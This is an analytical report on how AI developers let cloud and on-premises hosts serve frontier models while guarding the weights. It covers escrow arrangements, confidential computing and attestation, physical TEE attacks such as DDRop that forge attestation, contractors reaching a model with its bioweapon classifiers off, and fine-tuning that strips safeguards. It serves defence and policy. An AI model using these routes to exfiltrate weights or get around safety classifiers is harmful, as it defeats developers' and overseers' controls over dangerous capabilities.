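In early 2023 the workplace messaging company Slack wanted to use a large language model without letting the model's developer see its customers' messages. The obvious solution was for Slack to host the model itself, but as the company explained in 2024, developers of closed models didn't like giving their models to customers.

As a compromise, Slack used SageMaker, an AWS service for running models. The model ran in an "escrow" account, a private network inside AWS, where the developer couldn't reach Slack's data and Slack couldn't reach the weights. Slack called AWS the "trusted broker" between itself and the developer.

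This protected Slack and the developer from each other by entrusting both parties' secrets to AWS. Slack calls this a "zero-knowledge" environment, but AWS owned the machines, so the developer had in effect shared its weights with AWS.

Slack's engineers also had to do much of a host's work, including planning capacity and spreading traffic over several regions, according to a May 2026 post by Slack. The NVIDIA chips they needed were often unavailable, and new machines took time to start, so Slack paid to keep idle machines ready for busy periods. New versions of Anthropic's models, which Slack was using, often reached Bedrock weeks or months before SageMaker.

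By mid-2024 Bedrock had the government security approval that Slack needed, and Slack moved there. Slack had added Google Cloud by early 2026, partly because a backup inside AWS wouldn't help if all of AWS went down. Slack cites cost and delay, not a security failure, as its reasons for leaving the escrow account. Website owners gave hosts their keys for similar reasons, which suggests that a developer can't count on customers to tolerate an awkward arrangement for long just because it protects the weights.

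### Models in the customer's building

Google offers Gemini on machines it doesn't own. For one version, Gemini on GDC (Google Distributed Cloud) connected API, the customer buys a Dell server with eight NVIDIA chips in an exact configuration certified by Google. A Google technician installs the software on site. Google manages the software and the customer maintains the hardware, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*. Prompts stay on the customer's network.

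The server has to stay in contact with Google so that Google can check what software the server is running. Google Cloud's technical documentation says that if contact fails for more than 30 minutes in a row, the model shuts down until contact resumes. This gives Google something like a key owner's power to stop signing under Keyless SSL, but with a half-hour delay.

In June 2026, this product supported only Gemini 2.5 Flash. SiliconANGLE (2025) had reported on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro running on Google's on-premises platform the previous August, so customers were getting a fairly old model. The reason may be that certifying new models takes time, but an older and smaller model is also less of a loss if somebody defeats the hardware's protections.

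Some customers can't accept even that connection. In April 2026 the hosting company Cirrascale announced an air-gapped version of Gemini, with no link to the internet or to Google. Its chief executive, Dave Driggers, told VentureBeat that either Cirrascale or the customer owns the hardware. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) reports that the model exists only in the machine's working memory and disappears when the power goes off. If someone tampers with the machine, it shuts down and has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. New versions arrive through a brief private connection or on a replacement server.

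Driggers was promoting a product, so his account is not an independent test of it. An air-gapped machine can't check in every half hour, so Google can't turn it off remotely. If a customer stops paying or Google learns of misuse, someone has to go to the machine to shut it off, unless the software has its own time limit.

Google might not learn of misuse. SiliconANGLE describes built-in safety tools that let the organisation using the model detect harmful content and enforce its policies. These tools may be enough for a bank worried about careless employees. They help much less if the organisation itself wants to misuse the model, because it also controls the monitoring.

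A third company, separate from the developer and the customer, may maintain the machines. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says such an operator should handle the hardware, network and storage without holding readable weights or the keys that decrypt them. Google and Cirrascale's customers both depend on that separation, since Cirrascale can keep the servers in its own data centres.

### Published weights

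Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models, which can run on the same on-premises platform as Gemini. Mistral has also published the weights of many of its models. Customers can run these wherever they like, without a certified server or a visit from a technician. But the developer cannot withdraw a published model and usually does not know who is using it. One customer's wish for privacy is a poor reason to publish a model, because publishing gives the model to everyone else too.

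### Why developers accept outside hosts

Capacity is one reason for customers to want a choice of who runs the model. Slack had difficulty finding chips, which can happen when a customer depends on one supply. Claude Platform on AWS, Bedrock and Anthropic's own service have separate capacity, and Anthropic tells customers they can switch between them if one fails.

Some customers need their data to stay in a particular place. In July 2026, InfoQ (2026) reported that Claude in Foundry had no European data zone and that content flagged for review could leave Azure. It quoted an anonymous Reddit comment from a practitioner who said that a big Dutch bank did not allow Anthropic's models through Foundry for "this reason". The claim about the bank rests on that one comment, but Anthropic's documentation confirms the lack of a European zone. In November, it still listed only global and US options,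 although it now said that flagged content stayed on Azure's infrastructure.

Buying through an existing supplier is also easier. Microsoft says that most companies' AI projects stall over issues like procurement and governance rather than weak models. Microsoft benefits if customers believe this, but it's plausible that a large company would rather add Claude to an existing Azure bill than approve a new supplier. These purchases often also count towards an amount the company has already agreed to spend with its cloud provider.

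Government work can rule out forwarding prompts to the developer. AWS tells customers to choose Bedrock over Claude Platform if they need FedRAMP High, a US government security approval, or the Defense Department's Impact Levels 4 and 5. Those two levels cover sensitive but unclassified information. AWS also offers Fable 5.1 in GovCloud, its separate cloud for US government work. Classified work usually has to run on isolated networks, where forwarding is impossible. Google's early on-premises customers included Singapore's Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies, a defence agency, according to SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers*.

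A developer that refuses all outside hosts will lose some of these customers to competitors. In 2025, TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* noted that Anthropic and OpenAI did not support on-premises use of their latest models, which left Google with little competition in that market.

Refusing can also reduce safety. An organisation that can't get a closed model on acceptable terms may instead run one with published weights, with no outside monitoring. If published models are nearly as capable as the closed one, refusing does little to prevent misuse, though a leak of the closed one would also matter less. If they are much weaker, refusing protects a more valuable model, but the customer gives up more capability.

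### Adding hosts

Every host with a copy of the weights is another place to steal them from. Suppose that each host has a 2% chance per year of a compromise that exposes the weights, and that the hosts' chances are independent. This 2% is an assumption for the arithmetic, not an estimate for any real company. The chance that at least one of n hosts loses the weights within a year is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

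where p is the yearly chance for one host. With three hosts, P = 1 − 0.98³ = 0.0588, or 5.9%. Five hosts give 9.6% and ten give 18.3%. Three hosts over five years give 26%, if nothing changes in the meantime.

The formula assumes that each host is breached independently, but hosts buy from the same suppliers. NVIDIA makes the AI chips in Google's certified server and, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*, in the machines that run the Azure version. Google's server also relies on an Intel service to prove what software it is running. If an attacker found a flaw in a widely used chip, or in the developer's own software for serving the model, several hosts could be breached in the same week.

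If each host's own chance of theft stays at 2% a year, shared suppliers lower the chance of at least one theft below 5.9%, because thefts are more likely to hit several hosts in the same year. The chance would be 2% if every theft came from a cause that hit all three hosts together, and 6% if no two hosts ever suffered a theft in the same year.

The danger is losing every host at once. If three hosts each have a 2% chance of theft per year and their risks are independent, the chance of theft from all three in a year is 0.02³, or one in 125,000. Suppose instead that half of each host's risk comes from a shared flaw with a 1% chance per year of exposing them all. The chance of at least one theft falls to about 4.0%, but the chance of theft from all three rises to about 1%, more than a thousand times higher. If that happened, the developer would have nowhere safe to move its customers while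 it dealt with the theft.

Shared suppliers may also make the 2% figure wrong. A flaw that gives access to many hosts is worth more to an attacker than a flaw that gives access to one, so attackers will put more effort into finding it. And a developer that checks three hosts separately may rely on the same mistaken belief about a chip each time.

Slack, by contrast, added a second cloud to avoid "concentration risk", meaning that trouble at one provider could affect many of its AI features at once. Adding hosts makes an outage less likely to stop the service, because all of them would have to fail. But it also gives a thief more places to steal the weights, and breaching any one of them is enough, so a developer can't use the number of hosts as a general measure of safety.

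Developers also tend to use the same hosts. Bedrock serves models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral, Cohere and Amazon. Websites' private keys were similarly concentrated at a few hosts. AWS keeps a separate account for each developer, which should contain some break-ins, but a flaw in the software that serves all the models might affect more than one account. No developer can fix this concentration alone, and each may reasonably think that a large cloud protects its weights better than a small one.

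### A procedure for choosing

A developer can start with the arrangement that gives away the least custody and move on only if it fails to meet the customer's need:

1. Find out exactly what the customer needs that the developer's own service lacks, and which law, contract or policy requires it. "We buy everything through AWS" is a much weaker requirement than "AWS must be the only company that processes our data".
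2. If the need is for billing, login or the use of an existing spending commitment, forward requests through a reseller.
3. If prompts have to stay in a certain country or cloud, run the service on rented machines there. Look first for a suitable location at a host that already has the weights.
4. If a rule requires the cloud provider to operate the service, let it do so, but only after agreeing who will run the safeguards and how quickly the provider must switch the model off.
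5. If prompts can't leave the customer's building, install a locked-down machine. Use one that has to stay in contact with the developer, unless the customer's network forbids it, and choose the least capable model that will do the job.
6. If none of these is acceptable, refuse. Publish the weights only if it would be acceptable for anyone to have them permanently.

From step 3 onwards, the developer should also estimate how much a new host would add to the risk of theft, and be willing to turn down a customer whose business isn't worth the added risk.

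The steps can conflict with the aim of having few hosts. Suppose the Dutch bank's only objection is that its prompts might leave Europe. Forwarding them through Claude Platform on AWS would not solve this, because Anthropic offers only US or worldwide processing there. A European zone on Azure would meet the need at step 3 and leave Anthropic in charge, but it would put the weights in more data centres. The Google-managed service already has a European option, so it would require no new host, but Google would run the model and govern the data. Anthropic should probably prefer the Azure zone if it cares most about monitoring misuse, and the Google service if it cares most about limiting the number of copies.

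## Keeping weights unreadable to the host

The chips that run a model need its weights in readable form, even when the chips belong to a host the developer doesn't fully trust. Confidential computing is meant to confine the readable copy to a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the machine that the host's staff and software can't read. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the hardware blocks everything else on the machine, including the operating system, from the TEE's memory. It also disables the debugging tools that would let somebody watch a program run, and it can sign a report of what software the TEE is running.

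If this works, the host supplies the machines, power and network without ever having a readable copy of the weights.

### From an encrypted file to a running model

The developer first encrypts the weights on its own machines, usually with two keys. A data key encrypts the weights, and a second key, which stays in a key service, encrypts the data key. The host can then keep the encrypted weights in ordinary cloud storage. For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying the unencrypted copy left over from training, because it might be easier to steal than the encrypted one.

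The developer next measures the program that will load and run the model, which means computing a hash of its contents. The hash would change if anyone altered the program. The program isn't secret. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe it as a general loader that can serve many models, and they warn against putting secrets in it because the host could take it apart and find them.

When the host starts the program in a TEE, the hardware makes its own measurement of the program. The program creates a new key pair, and the hardware signs a report containing the measurement and the new public key, a process called attestation. Anyone can check the signature by following a chain of certificates back to the hardware's manufacturer, much as a browser follows a website's certificate back to a certificate authority.

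The program sends the report and the encrypted data key to the key service. The service checks the signature and looks for the measurement on its list of approved programs. If both checks pass, it decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the public key from the report, and sends it back. The host carries these messages but can't read the data key, because only the program in the TEE has the matching private key. The program then decrypts the weights inside the TEE and starts answering requests.

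The data key doesn't expire, so a lease needs another way to enforce its time limit. For example, the program could regularly send the developer's server a new random number and stop unless it gets back a signed reply with that number and a new end time. The host can't forge a reply or reuse an old one, and blocking replies only makes the model stop sooner.

A shorter lease lets the developer stop the model sooner but makes the service depend more on the developer's server. If a lease lasts 60 minutes and the program renews it when 30 minutes remain, the model can keep running for up to 60 minutes after the developer decides to refuse renewals. The developer's server can be down for up to 30 minutes without interrupting the service. With a 24-hour lease that the program renews halfway through, these limits become 24 hours and 12 hours.

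When the lease ends, the program has to overwrite the weights and the data key, both in the server's main memory and in the memory of the AI chips. If it only stopped answering requests, the weights would stay in memory, where an attacker could reach them. Cutting the power also clears ordinary memory, but not instantly, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic list "cold boot" attacks, which exploit that delay, among the physical risks. The developer can't watch the erasure, so it has to rely on having checked the program's code, perhaps with a signed final message from the program to confirm that it reached that step.

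### What the developer has to control

The key service gives the data key to any program on the approved list, so anyone who can change the list can get the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over a developer's administrator account at AWS. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in storage, edits the key's access policy to add themselves, and decrypts the weights outside any TEE.

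The developer also needs to know what each approved program does. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of this technology, notes that attestation proves what code the machine loaded but not that the code is correct. A host that builds the program could add a feature that leaks the weights, while customers might worry that a program built by the developer leaks their prompts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting all parties read the source code and making the build reproducible, so that each party can build the program and check that it gets an identical file.

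Outside code is harder to check. The program may include parts of an operating system, a language interpreter and many libraries, and a flaw in any of them could expose the weights. Attackers can also get in through the tools used to build the program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk showing that tools for building protected programs on Intel processors were delivered over an unencrypted connection. An attacker on the network could have inserted malware into them.

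The developer can put the key service in one of three places:

- **The cloud provider's own key service.** This is the most convenient option. AWS compares the measurements in a machine's report with those in the key's policy, and allows the request only if they match. But the provider could technically get around its own rules.
- **A machine that the developer owns.** This keeps the key away from the host, but the developer has to do more of the work. AWS tells customers who use an outside service to build their own way of receiving, reading and validating its reports. A mistake in that code could let a malicious program pass.
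- **Inside the TEE.** The key then never leaves the protected hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that RAND's two highest security levels, which are meant to withstand the most capable hackers and governments, effectively require this.

The last option also puts the key in the host's building. The developer can no longer end a lease by withholding the key, so the key service inside the TEE would have to check for renewals itself. At least while physical attacks on TEEs remain practical, a developer that worries mainly about the host may do better to keep the key service on its own premises, even though this falls short of RAND's standard.

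Wherever the service runs, Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise logging every use of the key. For particularly risky models, they suggest keeping the service offline except when a machine needs to load the weights. The lease can still be short if a separate server signs the renewals, because renewing doesn't require the data key.

The developer should decide which new versions of the serving program go on the approved list and when old ones come off it. But the host usually installs updates to the firmware, the low-level software that the processor relies on to protect the TEE. In August 2026, Intel (2026) announced fixes for flaws in the firmware module that manages its TEEs, and it rated those flaws high severity. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes a flaw that could let an administrator interfere with protected machines on some of AMD's newer processors. AMD also addressed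 this flaw with firmware updates. The developer can't install these updates at the host, but its key service can withhold keys from machines whose reports show old firmware.

### What a signed report leaves out

An attestation report may describe only how a machine started. AWS's *Attestable AMIs* explains that if somebody changes the software on a running machine, the measurements don't change until the machine restarts. An attacker who breaks into the serving program while it is running could therefore pass later checks. The developer could require regular restarts, each followed by a new report, which should catch lasting changes to the software but not an attacker who breaks in again after each restart.

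The key service must also reject any TEE running in debug mode, because debug mode lets the host look inside. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if a debug-mode program can decrypt the weights, somebody can probably decrypt them outside the TEE too.

An attestation report also doesn't necessarily show where a machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covered research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which adds attestation to the protocol that protects web traffic. The researchers found that a user could verify a genuine server and still send data to a compromised machine. They tried seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. The problem affected real services, including the system Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately.

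The key-release steps described above are probably less vulnerable to simple diversion, because a machine without the right private key can't decrypt the data key. But an approved program on a genuine chip could still be running in the wrong building, so the developer should approve individual machines as well as programs and have its key service check both.

### Extending the protection to AI chips

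A TEE in the server's main processor isn't enough by itself, because separate AI chips do most of the computation. Some of these chips, such as NVIDIA's H100 and the newer B200, can isolate their own memory and produce their own attestation reports.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways of getting weights into a protected AI chip. In the first, which is simpler for the developer to reason about, only the AI chip receives the key, so the main processor passes along encrypted weights that it can't read. In the second, a program in the main processor's TEE decrypts the weights, re-encrypts them for the AI chip, and sends them on. The weights are then briefly readable inside two TEEs, and a flaw in either could expose them.

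If the AI chip has no protection of its own, the host can attach it to the main processor's TEE. The hardware might allow only the TEE to use the AI chip, or the host might treat an entire virtual machine (a software-defined computer that shares a physical server with others), including the AI chip, as the TEE. The second option is easier, but it puts a whole operating system inside the protected area, which adds more places for bugs.

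In both versions, the weights travel unencrypted from the main processor to the AI chip. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this approach isn't completely secure, and the AI chip must still be able to isolate its memory and turn off its monitoring tools. These limits seem a good reason to prefer a host whose AI chips have built-in protection when serving a frontier model.

Large models also spread their weights over several AI chips, which constantly exchange data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left the security of the links between chips out of their 2025 paper. NVIDIA's B200 can encrypt the data sent over these links, although this slows the model somewhat.

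### How much the protection slows a model

The slowdown depends largely on the serving software. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares models running with the protection on and off, on a server with an Intel processor and eight B200 chips. With well-configured software, a model with 229 billion weights ran about 1.5% slower on four chips and about 3% slower on eight. But a smaller model on a single chip, with the serving software as supplied, ran 35% to 39% slower. Training on eight chips was 10% to 13% slower, which matters if a host also adapts models for its customers.

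The AI chips calculated at nearly full speed. Most of the delay came from encrypting the traffic between the chips and the commands that the main processor sent them. Sending one command took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. Asad and Grunseid also wrote a small test program that imitated one step of a model's work, using about 181 commands:

| How the program sent its commands | Protection off | Protection on | Slowdown |
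|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 2,644 microseconds | 6,358 microseconds | 140% |
| Recorded in advance and sent together | 2,500 microseconds | 2,589 microseconds | 4% |

At about 12 extra microseconds each, 181 commands account for only about 2,200 of the 3,700 microseconds lost in the first row, so each command probably added more than 12 microseconds in that test. Asad and Grunseid call the 12-microsecond figure a minimum. They also cite an independent study of the older H100, which traced the slowdown to the same path between the processor and the chip.

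Both researchers work at Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits if customers think the protection slows models little, though they published their test conditions in detail. They assumed the system was secure and measured only its speed, leaving out the time for attestation and start-up and any traffic between servers. The eight chips had about 1.46 TB of usable memory in total, enough for a trillion weights at one byte each but not at two. A developer whose model needs several servers can't assume it will slow down by only 3%.

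Restarting a machine for a fresh attestation may not take very long. Each chip could receive encrypted data at roughly 10 GB per second, so eight chips loading at once could receive 1 TB in about 12.5 seconds. Fetching the weights from storage would take additional time.

### What AWS claims about Mantle

Protecting weights and protecting customers' prompts are separate tasks. A host could decrypt every prompt and then pass it to a TEE that keeps the weights secret. Or it could keep prompts secret while its staff copied the weights from storage.

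AWS's claims about Mantle, its newer engine for running models on Amazon Bedrock, mainly concern prompts and responses. AWS says the design "eliminates any technical means for AWS operators to access customer data". AWS's post mentions weights only once, to say that the services handling them run on machines with signed attestation measurements. The design also keeps staff from signing in, which probably gives weights some protection too. But prompts pass through in seconds, while weights have to be sent by the developer and stored for months. AWS doesn't explain in the post who could read the weights during transfer or storage.

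In the talk *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, Wilson (2026), an Amazon vice president, lists running models without exposing prompts or weights to operators among the challenges of AI. Nitro is AWS's own hardware and software for dividing its servers into virtual machines. Wilson says that no person or system can log in to a Nitro server or read a virtual machine's memory.

Even AWS's promise about customers' data is subject to conditions for particular models, including those that require human review. What staff can see therefore depends on AWS's policies as well as its hardware.

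A developer that wants to check AWS's claims has several kinds of evidence:

| Claim or evidence | What it covers | What a developer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Staff can't sign in to Mantle | Customer data; weights only by implication | AWS's description |
| Mantle runs only signed software | Prompts and weights during use | AWS's description |
| Attested machines handle the weights | Prompts and weights during use | The measurements, if AWS shares them |
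| Security firm NCC Group's 2023 review | Nitro, before Mantle existed | The public report |
| Mathematical proof of isolation, 2026 | Separation between virtual machines | AWS's white paper |
| AWS's service terms | Limits on operators' access to Nitro | The contract |

The 330,000-line, computer-checked proof is the strongest technical evidence in the table. According to Wilson, it shows that the Nitro Isolation Engine, which AWS launched in 2026, prevents unauthorised flows of information between virtual machines. That should reassure a developer worried about another AWS customer on the same server. The proof doesn't show who can get the weights out of storage, or what would happen if AWS replaced the software.

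Pattern Labs and Anthropic also note that operators who are blocked from signing in to a machine may still have administrative controls. These controls could perhaps let an operator duplicate the machine or change its security rules without logging in. The two organizations add that outsiders can find it hard to verify limits on operators' access, though they cite the NCC review as one attempt to do so for Nitro.

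Developers that rent machines from AWS and run their own service can check more for themselves. Since September 2025, AWS has let customers verify that a machine is running approved software and restrict a key to machines that pass (AWS, 2025). Mantle uses the same feature, but in its post AWS describes no way for a developer to receive Mantle's measurements. Developers may have negotiated privately for access to them.

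With either arrangement, AWS's own hardware produces the report, so the developer still has to trust AWS. A report from an Intel or AMD processor at least involves a second company, though the host still has physical access to the processor.

### Attacks by people who can open the server

Researchers have broken the protection of Intel and AMD processors several times by placing a small device between the processor and its main memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two such attacks from 2025, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, which both extracted secrets from TEEs. Battering RAM worked only on an older type of memory, but TEE.fail worked on the type in current servers. SecurityWeek reported that TEE.fail could extract the keys that processors use to sign attestation reports. With those keys, an attacker could also undermine the protection on NVIDIA's AI chips and run AI software with no TEE at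 all.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a third attack in September 2026. It let an attacker read the memory of another customer's protected virtual machine on an up-to-date Intel system. The attacker could also start a new virtual machine and forge its measurement, so that it passed attestation as a trusted one. The attack can also interfere with protected machines on AMD processors. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reported that reading another machine's memory worked only in the default mode of Intel's system. The forgery also worked in a stricter mode.

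DDRop requires one brief visit to the server and control of the software that manages its virtual machines. The parts cost $159, excluding research and assembly. After the visit, the attacker can do the rest through software. De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest that a dishonest technician could get this access, or someone who tampers with a server before delivery, or a government that can compel a company to provide it. A host normally has both physical access to the server and control of that software.

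For a developer, the forged report is probably the greater danger. If a key service accepted one, it would send the data key straight to a program chosen by the host, who would not need to break into the developer's program. If the service accepts reports from any genuine processor, signing keys stolen from one machine anywhere might be enough to forge a report it accepts. Approving only particular machines limits the danger to those machines, but a dishonest host can open them.

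DDRop is a research demonstration and doesn't show that anyone has stolen a model this way. Most of the time, the weights are in the AI chips' own memory, which these attacks don't target directly. But if a developer first decrypts the weights in the main processor's TEE, the weights pass through the memory that the attacks target.

### How the manufacturers replied

AMD and Intel treated the 2025 memory attacks as outside the protection their products promise. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it did not plan to fix TEE.fail, because physical attacks were out of scope. It had given the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* about an attack that needed access to the motherboard. Intel said in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the new research did not change its position that such attacks were out of scope.

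AMD does sometimes fix problems that it considers out of scope. In December 2025, it released updates for an attack that required physical access and fell outside the promised protection, as described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. Perhaps it did so because new firmware could address that flaw. *TEE Anchor* explains that the weakness behind Battering RAM and TEE.fail lies in how the processor encrypts memory, so fixing it means changing the hardware. An older Intel design for consumer computers resisted this kind of attack, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for robust hardware fixes isn't realistic as of 2026.

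The manufacturers' position is consistent with how they define the technology. The *AMD SEV-SNP* primer explains that the design assumes whoever has the physical machine won't attack it, but protects against whoever runs the software that manages its virtual machines. In a cloud, these are usually the same company. The protection can therefore stop an outside hacker, or an administrator who never enters the building, but it relies on the company not to attack the machines itself.

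De Meulemeester and colleagues take a broader view, pointing out that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider. On this view, a defence that fails when the provider opens the server does not serve its main purpose. The manufacturers have been open about this limit, but a developer that reads only the phrase "even from the cloud provider" could easily miss it. RAND's highest security levels, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise them, call for a TEE with protections against physical attacks. Intel and AMD say they don't promise protection against this kind of attack on their current processors.

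*TEE Anchor* argues that well-guarded data centres are more resistant to attack because an attacker has to get to the machine. It proposes that organisations endorse the machines they operate, so that a report from an unknown machine would no longer be accepted. This would help against a criminal who buys a server and attacks it at home, but not against the host, which would be endorsing its own machines.

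Installing a model in a customer's building carries more risk than hosting it with a large cloud provider. The cloud provider has guards, many customers and a reputation to protect, while a single customer may keep the server in a locked room and hold the key. Google's certified server for Gemini relies on an Intel service to prove what it is running, so attacks that forge Intel reports could affect it. This strengthens the case for putting only older or less capable models on customers' premises.

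### Second lines of defence

If the TEE fails, a developer can still make theft slower, harder for one person to carry out, or easier to discover. These measures don't require perfect processors, but most of them depend on who administers them.

An egress limit can make stealing the weights take days instead of minutes. It belongs where data leaves the group of machines that hold readable weights, on equipment that the serving software can't reconfigure. It also has to cover backups, logs and maintenance connections, or a thief will use one of those instead. Because every host has the same weights, a thief who has broken into three hosts can take a different third from each and finish in a third of the time. A developer should therefore add up the limits across its hosts when calculating how long it has to notice a theft.

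Because the host usually runs the network, the developer could put a second limit inside the approved program, for example on how much text it can send per hour. The host can't change this limit without changing the program's measurement. The limit would slow a thief who hides weights in the model's answers, but not someone who had taken control of the program or was reading its memory directly.

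Two-person approval means that nobody can take a risky step alone. A developer might require it for adding a program to the approved list, decrypting weights by hand or raising an egress limit. It protects against one bribed employee or one stolen password, provided that a single administrator can't turn the requirement off. If both approvers work for the host, their employer can tell them to approve, so at least one should work for the developer. The host doesn't need a vote on changes to the approved list and the key service. The developer could also ask for an independent witness when technicians open a server.

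Tamper evidence, such as numbered seals, cameras and sensors that record when somebody opens a case, doesn't stop an attack but can reveal it afterwards. DDRop's device takes minutes to install, so a monthly inspection might find it weeks too late, or miss it if the attacker had already removed it. A sensor that makes the program erase the weights when the case opens would react faster. Cirrascale's servers for Gemini, which shut down if someone tampers with them, work similarly. The developer also has to check a server before the host takes delivery, in case somebody modified it on the way.

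| Measure | What it does if the host administers it | What the developer needs against the host itself |
|---|---|---|
| Egress limit | Slows outside intruders | No complete answer; a limit in the approved program covers only its own output |
| Two-person approval | Stops an employee acting alone | An approver who works for the developer |
| Tamper evidence | Exposes intruders and dishonest contractors | Seals, recordings and inspections under the developer's or a third party's control |
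| Logs of key use | Help the host investigate a break-in | A copy that the host can't alter |

Inspection is easiest where there are few machines. A developer could send someone every month to check a single server in a bank's basement, though the bank would have unsupervised access to it between visits. Checking thousands of servers at a cloud provider would cost far more, and the provider might not let a developer's inspectors near machines that also serve other customers.

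## Setting the host's duties

A developer's inspectors can enter a host's data centre only with the host's agreement. Good hardware may keep the weights unreadable, but the developer also needs the host to turn away dangerous customers, report break-ins and pay for any damage. The two companies have to settle these duties in a hosting licence, the contract under which the host serves the model.

### What a hosting licence has to cover

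Developers and cloud providers rarely publish these contracts. But many of the failures a licence should prevent have already happened to websites or AI developers, and they suggest what to include in it.

| Term | What the licence should settle | Failure it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Which versions the host may serve, and when it must retire them | An old version with a known flaw stays in service |
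| Places | Which data centres may hold the weights, with a list of every copy | After a theft, the developer can't find all its copies |
| Customers | Who may buy access, and who checks their identity | Someone the developer has banned signs up with the host |
| Sub-hosting | No partners without the developer's written consent | A company the developer has never heard of gets the weights |
| Changes to the model | Who may fine-tune it, on what data, and who tests the result | Further training removes the model's refusals |
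| Safeguards | Which ones the host must run, and who may switch them off | The host serves the model without them |
| Logs | What the host keeps, for how long, and who may read it | Nobody can investigate misuse afterwards |
| Incident notice | Which events the host must report, to whom and how fast | The developer hears about a theft too late to respond |
| Audit | What inspectors may see, and how often | Nobody checks the host's promises |
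| Deletion | What the host must erase when the contract ends, including backups | A copy outlives the contract |
| Liability | Who pays for a failure, and up to what limit | The host saves money on security at the developer's expense |

The list of copies matters most after a theft. Without it, a developer could overlook some copies, as the software company in Ayrey and Leon's account overlooked 12 certificates.

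A ban on sub-hosting works like a path length of 0, except that no browser enforces it. The developer's key server can keep the decryption key from a partner's machines, but some outsiders can do harm without it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an API key, a password that lets software call a model, and used models outside their assigned work. This access was available for several weeks, and for about two of them it could be used to reach Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the classifiers that block dangerous requests about biology.

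Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it in April 2026, and nobody took any weights. But it learned about the problem from an outside tip, so a licence should require the host to look for unauthorised use by its own staff and contractors, as well as report what it finds.

Fine-tuning needs its own term because a host can undo a model's safety training without stealing anything. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, warns that it might be impossible to show that a model's safeguards would hold if untrusted users could fine-tune it without moderation. Anthropic's basic standard for its own fine-tuning products was to filter the training data for harmful material and automatically test whether the resulting model was still harmless. A host that sells fine-tuning would have to do both, and the developer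 would want to see the test results before the host served the new model.

The safeguards themselves are harder to write into a contract, because they change. Anthropic (2026) still lists, on its policy page, the four layers that it planned in 2024:

- access controls suited to the type of user
- classifiers that check prompts and answers in real time
- slower monitoring that examines answers more closely afterwards
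- a rapid response when somebody finds a new way around the other layers.

If the host runs the service, it controls the accounts and the machines that run the classifiers. The developer may discover a new attack first, but its updated classifier helps only once the host has installed it. The licence therefore needs a deadline for installing updates, as well as a list of safeguards.

Some models differ only in their safeguards. According to rud.is (2026), Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Fable 5 comes with classifiers that block more requests, and Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation. A host that switched off Fable 5's extra classifiers would in effect be selling Mythos 5 to the public.

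A duty to report incidents is of limited use if the deadline runs from the day the host discovers a theft. The intruder at GoDaddy was inside for 72 days before the company noticed, so a promise to report within 24 hours of discovery would have made little difference. It's better to list warning signs that the host must report before it knows their cause, such as an unexplained use of the decryption key, traffic above the egress limit, or a server opened without approval. A thief with a fast connection could still finish within minutes, so notice would often come too late to stop the theft, but it would help the developer protect its other hosts and warn the authorities.

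Liability gives the host a reason to take care, but a cap on liability can remove most of that reason. Suppose, for illustration, that a theft would cost the developer $1 billion and has a 2% chance of happening each year. The expected loss is $20 million a year. If the licence caps the host's liability at $50 million, the host's share of that loss is $1 million a year. A security measure that costs $5 million a year and halves the risk would save $10 million a year in expected losses, but only $500,000 of that would go to the host. Unless the host fears for its reputation, it has no financial reason to buy the measure.

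Few hosts would accept a liability cap as high as $1 billion, so the developer should write the important security measures into the licence instead of relying on the threat of damages.

### Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic announced Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and AWS made them available on Bedrock. To use either model, customers had to accept a setting named provider_data_share. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*, this setting allowed AWS to send their prompts and the model's outputs to Anthropic, which could keep them for up to 30 days and have staff review them. With earlier models on Bedrock, prompts and outputs had stayed inside AWS.

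Anthropic said it needed the data to catch new kinds of attack and new jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. That makes sense because a classifier mostly blocks what it has learned to recognise. An unfamiliar attack may get through, and somebody has to study stored conversations to find out how. Anthropic applied the condition wherever it offered the two models and expected to apply it to future models of similar capability. One Reddit commenter quoted by InfoQ defended the condition, saying Anthropic was collecting the data to detect misuse, not to train its next model.

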